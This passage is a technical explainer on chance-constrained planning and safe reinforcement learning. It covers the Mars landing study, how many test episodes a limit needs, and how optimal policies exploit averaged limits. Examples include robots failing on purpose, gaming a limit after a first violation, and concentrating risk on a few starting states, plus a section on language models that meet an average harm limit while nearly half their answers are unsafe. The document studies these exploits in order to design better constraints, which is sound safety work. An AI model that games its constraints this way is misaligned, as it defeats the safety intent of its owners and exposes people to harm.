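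Many owners ask for a limit because they can't say how much return a violation is worth. They can still check whether they agree with the multiplier that results from the limit. For the robot with two routes, a 5% limit gives a multiplier of 44.4, so a violation counts as a loss of 44.4 units of return, which is more than four deliveries by the short route earn.

A planner can draw the curve before anyone chooses δ. For each λ, the backward recursion gives a policy that is optimal when the limit equals that policy's own violation probability, so varying λ gives a series of points on the curve.

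### The Mars landing study

Ono and colleagues planned a simulated landing on a 2 km square of real Martian terrain under three different limits on the probability of failure. The spacecraft can correct its projected landing point three times, by up to 3,000, 20 and 6 metres, and each correction has a random error. Landing on a steep slope or a rock counts as a failure. The planner minimises the distance the rover must then drive to visit a given number of scientific targets.

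| Limit | Computed risk | Expected drive | Multiplier (metres per unit of probability) | Best aim point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.990% | 637.81 m | 725.2 | near target D |
| 0.1% | 0.0160% | 644.82 m | 801.0 | near target E |
| 0.01% | 0.0094% | 645.54 m | 910.5 | near target E |

The method uses the union bound, so the computed risk is an upper bound on the probability of failure. For limits of 1% and 0.01%, the computed risk is close to the limit, but for 0.1% it is only about a sixth of the limit. The drive from target D is shorter, but the ground around target E has fewer obstacles. When λ passes about 800, the best aim point changes from D to E and the risk drops from above 0.1% to 0.016%, with no value of λ giving a risk in between.

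The spacecraft can choose between the two aim points at random. If it aims for D with probability 8.6% and for E otherwise, the computed risk is exactly 0.1% and the expected drive is 644.22 m, a saving of 60 centimetres. The error bound that Ono and colleagues compute shows that no policy within the limit could save more than 67 centimetres.

An operator has good reason to refuse the coin toss here, even if it saved more. A spacecraft lands only once. If the coin comes up D, the operator knows before entry that this landing has a computed risk of 0.99%, ten times the limit, with no other landings to bring the average down. A delivery robot makes thousands of trips, so its risk does average out over them. But its owner may still not want to tell someone hurt in the yard that the robot went there because of a coin toss.

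There may also be a deterministic policy inside the gap that no value of λ produces. Ono and colleagues checked this on a simplified landing with only the first correction, where they could try all four million aim points. Over 100 random placements of the targets, with a limit of 0.1%, their method found the best aim point in 24 cases. In the other 76, its result was worse than the best by less than the method's error bound.

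The table would also help a mission team choose the limit. Lowering the limit from 1% to 0.01% cuts the computed risk by a factor of about 100 and adds 7.7 metres to a 638-metre drive, so a limit of 1% seems hard to justify.

Stricter limits led to longer paths on the study's path-planning maps. Over 100 random maps, the planned path had a mean length of 82.6 cells at a limit of 1%, 86.7 at 0.1% and 87.2 at 0.01%. The second tightening added less length than the first because it removed only 0.09 percentage points of permitted risk, compared with 0.9, and the added length per percentage point was about the same for both.

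### Limits that no policy can meet

The delivery robot can't get its probability of violation below 1%, so a limit of 0.5% has no solution. Ono and colleagues' algorithm tests for this before it searches for λ. It first solves the problem without the limit. If the resulting policy is safe enough, λ is zero and no search is needed. Otherwise, it ignores the operating cost and computes the lowest risk that any policy can achieve. If this is above the limit, it reports that the problem is infeasible.

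Without such a test, a learning algorithm may give little sign that anything is wrong. If a robot always takes the long route under a limit of 0.5%, the update rule and step size from the navigation experiment of Chen and colleagues raise λ by 0.00001 per episode on average. At that rate, λ takes 100,000 episodes to rise by 1, which looks much like slow convergence.

One remedy is to first train a policy for safety alone. If it meets the limit, the limit is achievable. If it doesn't, either the limit is too strict or the training was not good enough, and the result doesn't show which.

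At δ = 0, limits on unsafe steps and on unsafe episodes are equivalent. A planner then does not need a multiplier if there are finitely many states and actions and it knows the transition probabilities. It deletes every action that can lead to a violation, then repeatedly deletes every action that can lead to a state with no actions left, and maximises the return over the actions that remain. The delivery robot has no actions left after this procedure. Models with normally distributed errors, such as the one for the Mars landing, also have none left unless the planner truncates the error distribution, because errors of any size are possible.

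Even where zero risk is achievable, the multiplier may grow without bound as δ approaches zero. Let the robot choose how closely to pass a crowd, with a closeness x between 0 and 1. Suppose that it gains x in return and commits a violation with probability x². The best choice within the limit is x = √δ, and so

λ = 1/(2√δ).

Suppose a robot chooses x to maximise x − λx², where x is its reward, x² is its probability of violation and λ is the penalty weight. It chooses x = 1/(2λ), so the smallest λ that meets the limit is 5 for a limit of 1%, 50 for 0.01% and 500 for 0.0001%. No finite λ meets a limit of zero, because 1/(2λ) is always above zero and leaves some risk. A limit of zero therefore needs a direct ban on unsafe actions instead of a large penalty.

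This growth requires a continuous choice. With finitely many states and actions, there are finitely many deterministic policies, so the curve of return against δ consists of finitely many straight pieces, and its first slope is finite, though it may be steep.

### How many test episodes a limit needs

A policy that is supposed to meet a limit of 1% needs a test. Suppose that its true violation probability is 1% or more. The probability of seeing no violation in n independent test episodes is then at most 0.99ⁿ. If n is large enough to bring this below 5%, a clean test is good evidence that the true probability is below 1%. For a general limit, the condition (1 − δ)ⁿ ≤ 1 − c, where c is the required confidence, gives

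n ≥ log(1 − c) / log(1 − δ).

*Pass-Fail Testing* (Gilliam, Leigh and colleagues, 2009), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives this formula for detectors of hidden contraband. At 95% confidence, it requires 59 episodes without a violation for a limit of 5%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes the "rule of 3", a shortcut that drug-safety specialists use. If none of n patients has a particular side effect, the upper limit on its risk is about 3/n.

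The 95% means that a policy that breaks the limit passes the test at most 5% of the time, not that a policy that passed has a 95% probability of being safe.

Common evaluations use too few episodes to verify strict limits. *Certified Safety Curation* (2026) computes exact upper limits on the violation probability of learned policies from 100 episodes each. Even 100 episodes without a violation can establish only that the probability is below about 3%. But 100 episodes are enough to identify bad policies. In eight of the 15 settings that failed, more than half of the episodes exceeded the cost budget.

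A test that allows some violations has to be longer than one that allows none. The usual method is the Clopper–Pearson bound. After k violations in n episodes, the upper bound is the violation probability at which the chance of seeing k or fewer violations equals one minus the confidence level, for instance 10% for 90% confidence. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) lists the shortest tests that certify a limit of 5% with 90% confidence. The last two columns below follow from the binomial distribution.

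| Violations allowed | Episodes | Chance of passing if the true rate is 4% | If the true rate is 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 16% | 25% |
| 10 | 306 | 32% | 69% |
| 100 | 2,275 | 85% | over 99% |

All three tests pass a bad policy, one with a true violation rate of 5%, at most 10% of the time. The longer tests are more likely to pass a good policy.

The tester has to fix the number of episodes in advance. GS and colleagues suggest extending a test only while certification still looks possible. This saves episodes but gives a bad policy extra chances to pass, unless the bound accounts for the repeated checks. In the extreme case, a tester who starts again after every violation will eventually see 299 violation-free episodes in a row from almost any policy.

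Belzner and Wirsing have a similar problem when they test a finished policy. After every test episode, they update their confidence that the policy meets the safety requirement, and they stop when it reaches 98% or drops to 2%. If the policy must be safe in 85% of episodes, 24 safe episodes in a row are enough to pass. A policy that is safe exactly 85% of the time does this in 2% of tests, and in other tests it may still pass after more episodes. Policies close to the limit can therefore pass by luck in much more than 2% of tests.

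The result also applies only to the conditions of the test. GS and colleagues ran trained policies for 10,000 episodes per setting and counted an episode as a failure if the robot did not complete its task or its total cost exceeded 100. One navigation policy failed in 2.9% of episodes, within a limit of 5%. When they added the lower of two levels of random noise to its observations, it failed in 38.9%.

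The study also compared verdicts at limits of 1%, 2.5%, 5% and 10%. A simulated four-legged robot passed at 5% under small disturbances to its observations and actions, with an upper bound of 3.2% on its probability of violation. This is an average over nine combinations of disturbances, two of which had upper bounds of 5.1% and 6.9%. The average is therefore not a reliable guide for an owner who expects the larger disturbances.

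### Why designers train to a stricter limit

The best policy under a chance constraint usually uses up the whole tolerance, so its true violation rate is exactly at the limit. The measured rate then varies around the limit by chance. Lu (2020), in *Estimating Instrument Performance*, gives the standard deviation of a measured rate as

√(p(1 − p)/n),

where p is the true rate. For p = 1% and 1,000 episodes, this is 0.31 percentage points. The expected number of violations is 10, and about 96% of tests will show between 4 and 16.

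Comparing the measured rate directly with the limit is therefore a poor test. If the limit is 1% and the test accepts any policy with at most 10 violations in 1,000 episodes, a policy with a true rate of 1% passes 58% of the time. A policy with a true rate of 1.2%, which breaks the limit, passes 35% of the time.

A test with 95% confidence has the opposite problem, because it almost always rejects a policy that sits exactly at the limit. In the test with 299 clean episodes, a policy with a true rate of 1% passes only 5% of the time, although it meets the limit. A policy with a true rate of 0.1% passes 74% of the time. To pass 95% of the time, a policy would need a true rate of 0.017%, about a sixtieth of the limit.

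Designers can train to a stricter limit or run a longer test, and they can use the multiplier to estimate how much expected return they would lose with a stricter limit. For the delivery robot with two routes, training to 4% instead of 5% lowers the expected return by 0.44 per delivery. The resulting policy has an 85% chance of passing a test of 2,275 episodes. If there is time for only 306 episodes, even a policy trained to 3% has only a 69% chance of passing, and the loss in expected return is twice as large.

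Confirming that the violation rate is below the limit takes many observations when the two are very close. *How many to sample?*, a guide to monitoring animal welfare, gives a sample size of 29,799 observations for an expected upper limit of 1.1%, at 95% confidence, on a harm whose true rate is 1%.

Testing several conditions at once requires a larger margin between the observed failure rate and the limit. GS and colleagues trained a simulated car that failed in 4.60% of 10,000 episodes, but it did not pass at a limit of 5% because the upper bound on its failure probability was 5.10%. The bound was this high because they were testing nine noise settings and had divided the permitted 10% chance of error among them. If they had tested only this setting, the upper bound would have been about 4.9% and the car would have passed.

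A margin also protects against training that misses its target. On Tangri and Calliess's three tasks, training with the exact indicator gave average violation rates of 3.0%, 6.0% and 4.1% over the second half of training, all above the 2% tolerance. Their own method, based on Cantelli's bound, usually keeps the violation rate below the tolerance. When they trained it under a range of tolerances on a small grid with icy tiles, the violation rates settled between a quarter and a half of each tolerance.

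The violation rate can be acceptable even if training never meets the stricter limit. On two of the three tasks, every run of Tangri and Calliess's method ended with Cantelli's bound above 2%, but 56 of these 60 runs had an actual violation rate of 2% or less. With either method, the tolerance set in training poorly predicts the actual violation rate. A designer can adjust the tolerance until the measured rate is right, but the final test then needs new episodes, because the earlier ones influenced the choice of policy.

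### Episodes add up

Risk adds up over episodes as it does over the steps within one. A tolerance of 1% per episode allows a 63% probability of at least one violation in 100 independent episodes. If violations cluster, for example on market days, that probability is lower, but the expected number of episodes with a violation is still 1.

The length of an episode also matters. If an engineer splits each delivery into two episodes of 50 steps and keeps the limit at 5% for each, the probability of a violation during a whole delivery can reach 10%. A tolerance means little unless it is stated with the length of an episode and the number of episodes the system will run.

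For a spacecraft, the episode is the mission, so the limit per episode is the one the operator cares about. But if a delivery robot makes 20 deliveries a day on 250 days a year, a tolerance of 5% per delivery permits 250 deliveries with a violation each year.

The owner could start from the year instead. To keep the probability of any violation in n independent episodes within Δ, the limit per episode has to be

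δ = 1 − (1 − Δ)^(1/n),

which is close to Δ/n when Δ is small. With Δ = 5% and 5,000 deliveries, δ is about 0.001%. The long route, with violations in 1% of deliveries, is about a thousand times too risky.

Even if the robot had a route that was safe enough, a test could hardly confirm it. Showing with 95% confidence that the robot meets a limit of 0.001% requires about 292,000 deliveries without a violation, which would take one robot 58 years. A simulator could run that many episodes, but the result would depend on how well it reproduces rare events. Gilliam and colleagues warn that very strict criteria can lead to "impossibly large numbers of pass-fail tests", and advise looking for another verification method in such cases.

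## What a policy may do in the episodes it is allowed to fail

A tolerance of 5% limits the share of deliveries that contain a violation. It doesn't restrict what the robot does in those deliveries, whether it fails by accident or on purpose, or which customers are affected. An optimal policy uses that freedom whenever doing so raises the return, so it can satisfy the chance constraint exactly and still do things its owner would never have approved.

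### After the first violation

The exact conversion applies the penalty λ only when the violation flag flips, so a robot that brushes against somebody at step 60 can drive through the crowd for the remaining 40 steps without further penalty. If this raised the number of unsafe steps in a bad delivery on the short route from 20 to 60, the mean number of unsafe steps per delivery would rise from 2 to 6, but the share of deliveries with a violation would stay at 10%.

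In *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies*, Schmid and colleagues simulated a vehicle that had to stay close to a central point and keep out of a restricted area in 90% of runs. They compared a policy penalized by λ once with one penalized by λ at every unsafe step, and tuned λ so that both met the 90% requirement. With the per-step penalty, the vehicle left the restricted area as fast as it could. With the single penalty, it carried on through the area, which lowered the average operating cost from 7,580 to 7,260.

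Penalizing only the first violation in an episode can also make that violation more attractive, especially early on, when many unrestricted steps remain. In a second simulation, a fishery had to catch as much as possible in 100 time steps while keeping at least 13 units of fish in the water with a probability of 75%. Below that level the stock almost never recovered. The policy penalized only for its first violation fished harder early on, and when the stock was in serious danger it tried to catch whatever was left.

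### Failing on purpose

The one-step example from *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* shows deliberate failure in its simplest form. Its best policy chooses with equal probability between an action that has zero cost but is always unsafe and an action that has a cost of 1 and is safe half of the time. As a result, 25% of runs are safe, as required, 25% fail by chance, and 50% fail because the policy chose the action that is always unsafe. Failing deliberately does not reduce the cost of the safe runs, which is 1 under any policy.

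An option that is certain to break the rule is worth choosing if it gains more return per unit of violation probability than any option that only risks breaking it. For the delivery robot, the short route gains 4 units of return over the long route and adds 9 percentage points of risk. A third option that always breaks the rule would have to earn more than 50 per delivery to beat that rate. If it earned 60, the best policy would use it for about 4% of deliveries and the long route for the rest, which would raise the expected return from 7.8 to 8.2. The violation rate would still be 5%, but four in five violations would be deliberate.

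Allowing failures lowers a policy's expected cost most when success has a high cost and failure has almost none. Schmid and colleagues simulated a delivery robot that has to reach a target past obstacles in at least 60% of runs while using as little battery as possible. The standard policy "gives up" in some runs to save battery and takes a long, safe route in the rest. Over 1,000 runs, its successful deliveries had an average cost of 21.8, compared with 19.7 under an alternative objective that ignores the cost of failed runs.

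The experiments also varied the required success rate on a map with a narrow slit between obstacles. Under the standard objective, the cost of successful runs stayed the same however many failures were allowed, and only the number of runs that never left the start changed.

Schmid and colleagues had warned in the earlier paper that such policies may be "controversial" for many applications. They considered the standard problem suitable for tasks that repeatedly restart from the same state and in which the constraint no longer matters once the system has violated it. The later paper also distinguishes reversible from irreversible violations. Letting a building warm up to 26 °C to save money may be a sensible trade, but saving fuel has no benefit if the aircraft crashes.

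### Counting only the cost of safe runs

The alternative objective gives each run a weight a between 0 and 1. With K for the operating cost of a run and Z for the episode indicator, the problem is to minimise

E[aK]  subject to  E[a(1 − Z)] ≥ 1 − δ.

With a = 1 for every run, this is the standard problem. When the optimiser can also choose a, the Lagrangian is, apart from a constant, E[a(K − λ(1 − Z))]. For a fixed λ, the best choice is a = 1 for safe runs that cost less than λ and a = 0 for all others. The policy then maximises

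E[ (1 − Z) max(0, λ − K) ].

A failed run earns nothing, however cheap it was, so the robot no longer gains by staying at the start.

The weight drops high-cost runs whether they end safely or not. Schmid and colleagues explain that if every safe run counted and no unsafe one did, a policy could remove a run's high cost from the objective by making the run unsafe. With the weight, the policy has no incentive to make a high-cost run unsafe, but it has no incentive to keep it safe either.

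The reward at the end now depends on the total cost, so the state must include the cost so far as well as a record of any violation. After the last step, the policy also chooses whether to count the run. With these additions the problem is again a constrained MDP, and Schmid and colleagues prove that its optimal policies solve the original problem. The larger state takes more computation. In their experiments, 2,500 grid positions and 225 cost levels made about 560,000 states, and each trial value of λ took between 80 and 110 seconds.

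They compared the two objectives on four maps, aiming for 60% success on each. The table shows mean costs over 1,000 simulated runs.

| Map | Successful runs: standard | Successful runs: alternative | Failed runs: standard | Failed runs: alternative | All runs: standard | All runs: alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 16.38 | 16.23 | 0.96 | 6.85 | 9.84 | 12.53 |
| Simple-Slit | 16.23 | 14.31 | 0.68 | 6.75 | 9.46 | 11.39 |
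| Zigzag | 13.30 | 12.63 | 0.72 | 6.83 | 8.47 | 10.16 |
| Balls | 9.21 | 7.04 | 0.73 | 4.10 | 5.85 | 5.93 |

Under the standard objective, a failed run has a cost below 1 because the robot barely moves. Under the alternative, failed runs are real attempts that go wrong near an obstacle. The cost of successful runs falls by 1% to 24%, but the average cost over all runs rises by up to 27%, so an owner who also pays for the battery in failed runs would be worse off.

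The alternative can still allow deliberate failure. In the one-step example, the even mix has an objective value of 0.25, because a quarter of the runs are safe and cost 1 each. Always taking the costly action makes half of the runs safe, but only half of those are counted, so the value is again 0.25. Schmid and colleagues note this tie and propose a second optimisation to find the safest optimal policy. But this second optimisation maximises E[a(1 − Z)], the safety of the runs that count, which is 25% for both policies here. Separating them would require maximising the unweighted probability of safety while holding the first optimum fixed. In longer tasks, Schmid and colleagues found no measurable ties of this kind.

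Schmid and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning on the alternative objective. Because the reward arrives only at the end of a successful run, they trained in stages. They began with a large λ and random starting points, switched to the real starting point, and then adjusted λ until about 60% of runs succeeded. Training took between 91 and 132 minutes. The learned policies generally behaved like those from dynamic programming, but their successful runs had higher costs on three of the four maps. On Simple-Slit the cost was 16.30 instead of 14.31, because the learned policy never used the slit. They suggest that a search starting from a very safe policy may settle on a cautious route. The comparison is also slightly unequal, since the reported averages imply success rates of 63% to 66% for the learned policies and 57% to 62% for dynamic programming.

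### Failures that fall on a few starting states

A limit on the violation probability averaged over starting states allows a policy to concentrate all its failures in a few of those states. If the robot serves 20 addresses equally often and one of them lies behind a busy market, a 5% limit allows it to drive through the market on every delivery to that address, which exposes the people there to a violation probability of 100%, as long as it commits no violations on deliveries to the other 19.

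A modeller can introduce this averaging without intending to. In *Vulcan*, which presents a planning algorithm for large chance-constrained MDPs, Ayton and Williams (2018) point out that a random starting state can be represented by adding a dummy state whose first transition leads to the real starting state. A limit that applies from the dummy state is a limit on the average over the real starting states.

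Geibel and Wysotzki instead required the risk to stay within the tolerance from every starting state of interest. On their 6 × 6 grid, the policy that ignored risk exceeded the 13% tolerance from only two of the 25 possible starting squares, so an average over all squares could easily have hidden these violations.

In the earlier example with shortcuts to three addresses, the best randomised policy under a 5% limit on the average gained 3.25 per delivery, with violations in 9% of deliveries to A, 6% to B and none to C. A 5% limit at each address allows the shortcuts in 56%, 63% and 71% of deliveries respectively, for an average gain of 3.11. Spreading the risk evenly therefore lowers the gain by only 0.14 per delivery if the robot may randomise. A deterministic robot would lose the whole gain, because always taking the shortcut to any of the addresses would cause violations in more than 5%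 of deliveries there.

Geibel and Wysotzki also warn that there may be no single deterministic policy based only on the current state that is best for every starting state. Suppose two starting points lead into the same corridor, one after a 4% risk and the other after none, and a shortcut in the corridor adds a 3% risk. A robot from the second start may take the shortcut, but one from the first would exceed the limit with a total risk of 6.9%, so the choice in the corridor has to depend on where the robot started.

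The problem also occurs in the training of language models, where each user prompt acts as a starting state. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls it "safety compensation". Each answer is given a harm cost, positive if the answer is unsafe and negative if it is safe. Two answers with costs of −10 and 5 average −2.5, which satisfies a limit of zero even though the second answer is unsafe. In one experiment, a model met the limit on average while nearly half of its answers were unsafe, and further training under that limit did not make it safer.

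Peng and colleagues replace the cost C with max(C, 0), so that very safe answers can't offset unsafe ones, and require its average to be zero, which amounts to banning unsafe answers on every prompt. In their experiments, this reduced unsafe answers but did not eliminate them. A yes-or-no indicator of unsafe answers already prevents the offsetting, but its average can still be low when the model always fails on a few prompts.

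### Ending the episode or charging for failure

Ending the episode at the first violation rules out further violations. Ayton and Williams assume episodes end this way because they have disasters in mind, such as the loss of an exploration vehicle. They add in a footnote that the assumption is not strictly necessary, but lets them avoid discussing how an agent should act after failing.

Ending the episode early also discourages deliberate failure if the remaining steps would have earned reward. But if every step carries a penalty, failing early reduces the total. In a 100-step episode, a robot that is penalized 1 per step avoids a penalty of 95 by crashing at step 5. In the four-map experiments of Schmid and colleagues, a collision effectively ended the run, and the standard policy still failed deliberately. It could do so without crashing, because staying near the start also counted as a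 failure.

A charge for failure in the objective seems to address the motive directly. Let p be the violation probability and F a fixed charge for each episode with a violation. The objective becomes

J − Fp = (J − λp) + (λ − F)p,

where λ is the optimal multiplier without the charge. The old optimal policy already maximises the first bracket. If F is at most λ and the limit binds, it also has the largest permitted p, so it remains optimal. A moderate charge therefore changes nothing at all. For the delivery robot, λ is 44.4, so a charge of 40 leaves it on the short route in four out of nine deliveries. A charge of 50 sends it along the long route every time. In the one-step example, the charge has to exceed 2 before the controller stops choosing the free action.

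A fixed penalty for each failed episode can reduce the number of failures below the tolerance, but it treats accidents and deliberate failures alike. It also doesn't change behaviour after the first violation, because the agent has already incurred it by then. A penalty for each unsafe step would give the robot a reason to leave the crowd, and it could be used alongside the exact limit on the violation probability.

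Ayton and Williams propose a related option, in which the tolerated probability of violation rises with the policy's expected reward. The mission planner specifies how much risk each level of reward justifies. This prevents a policy from taking a large risk for a small gain, but it still doesn't control how the policy fails or how the risk is distributed across starting states.

### A second limit on unsafe steps

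The owner can keep the 5% limit on violations and add a limit on the expected number of unsafe steps. The second limit must exceed 0.05, or the union bound makes the first redundant. The delivery robot's optimal policy averages 0.9 unsafe steps per delivery, or 18 per delivery with a violation. A limit of 0.9 would still allow this policy but rule out one that took the short route equally often and stayed in the crowd longer after each violation. With the flag in the state, the new limit adds one constraint to the linear program, although the best solution may now mix three deterministic policies instead of two.

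A limit on the expected number of unsafe steps controls the total time in danger, so a policy can still fail deliberately if its failures are short. The easiest way to keep them short may be to fail late. In the fishery simulation, the policy penalised at every unsafe step protected the stock until near the end, then deliberately crashed it to increase the catch. It caught 121.69 units, compared with 130.13 for the policy penalised only once, at the same 75% safety. Schmid and colleagues conclude that penalties for every unsafe step don't necessarily produce meaningful behaviour either. Because the limit applies to an average, a policy can also meet it while being unsafe from a particular starting state.

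### A limit that holds again at every later state

Deliberate failure and the concentration of risk both depend on averaging, which lets the policy take too much risk in some situations and make up for it in others. In *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Ho, Becker and colleagues (2023) study tasks in which the agent can't observe the full state and has to keep its expected cost within a limit. They call the result of this averaging "stochastic self-destruction".

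In one example, a rover chooses between two tunnels. Tunnel A has a higher reward but may contain rocks, which would cause damage with a cost of 10, and the limit on expected cost is 5. A sensor reading raises the probability of rocks to 80% half of the time and lowers it to 20% the other half, so the expected cost of entering is 8 after a bad reading and 2 after a good one. These average to 5, which is within the limit, so the optimal policy enters tunnel A even after a bad reading, although tunnel B is available and safe.

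Ho and colleagues require the cost so far plus the expected cost ahead to stay within the limit after every possible history. On six test problems, a standard planner broke this limit in 36% to 75% of trials, while their planner never did. On the five problems with positive rewards, their planner earned 2% to 39% less than the standard one. Some of that loss may come from the search algorithm. On one larger problem with the limit effectively removed, their planner reached a reward of 14.9 in five minutes, while an unconstrained planner reached 23.9.

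If the agent can observe a violation and the cost jumps to 1 when it happens, the cost so far exceeds δ at once, so this rule bans every policy with any risk. One can instead set the cost of each action to its probability of causing the first violation. The expected total is the same, but the rule now requires the risk already taken plus the risk ahead to stay within δ. A looser version counts only the risk ahead. In both versions, the limit has to apply after the policy has drawn its action. Otherwise a robot could drive into the crowd with a probability of 5% and still satisfy the limit as measured before the draw.

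*Recursive Constraints to Prevent Instability in Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Sedwards and Czarnecki, 2022) applies the looser version to each action. In every state, the agent takes the best action whose failure probability is within the limit, or the safest action if none qualifies. In the one-step example, this rule always selects the costly action, which doubles the probability of staying safe to 50% and the expected cost to 1. It also prevents the robot from concentrating its failures on the address behind the market.

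The rule can make learning unstable, because the risk of an action depends on what the agent does later. In an example by Lee and colleagues, the agent may return to the state where it chooses between left and right, and the probability of failure must not exceed 85%. Going left once and then always right fails with a probability of 82%, so left looks acceptable. But a policy that always goes left fails with a probability of 89%. The learner therefore switches to right, finds left acceptable again, and keeps alternating. Their algorithm uses recursive constraints to prevent this oscillation.

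*Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sets a similar goal for neural networks. From every state where the required success probability is achievable, the policy has to achieve it at the lowest cost, and elsewhere it should make success as likely as possible. The paper also warns that an agent whose learning signal is too sparse may minimise cost by staying near the start. The robot that gives up behaves similarly, but giving up was the true optimum in that case, so more training would not have changed its behaviour.

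Renewing the limit is the only one of these remedies that addresses both deliberate failure and concentrated risk, but it can greatly reduce the expected return. It would rule out the delivery robot's coin toss and leave only the long route, with an expected return of 6. For tasks without a fixed end, *Computing Optimal Non-stationary Policies for the Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Problems* (2026) shows that a lottery over policies always attains the optimum, while in some cases no fixed policy based on the current state can match it within the safety limit. A limit that applies again after the draw can rule out such lotteries. The loss can also be small. Ayton and Williams replaced the overall limit with a condition that each history must satisfy on its own, and on problems small enough to check, their policies were on average a few per cent below the optimum.

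A limit on the probability of violation doesn't constrain what the policy does after an accident. Once the flag has flipped, the risk of a first violation is zero, so imposing the limit again has no effect. An owner who wants the robot to leave the crowd still has to penalize the later steps, limit them, or reset the flag when the robot is back on safe ground.
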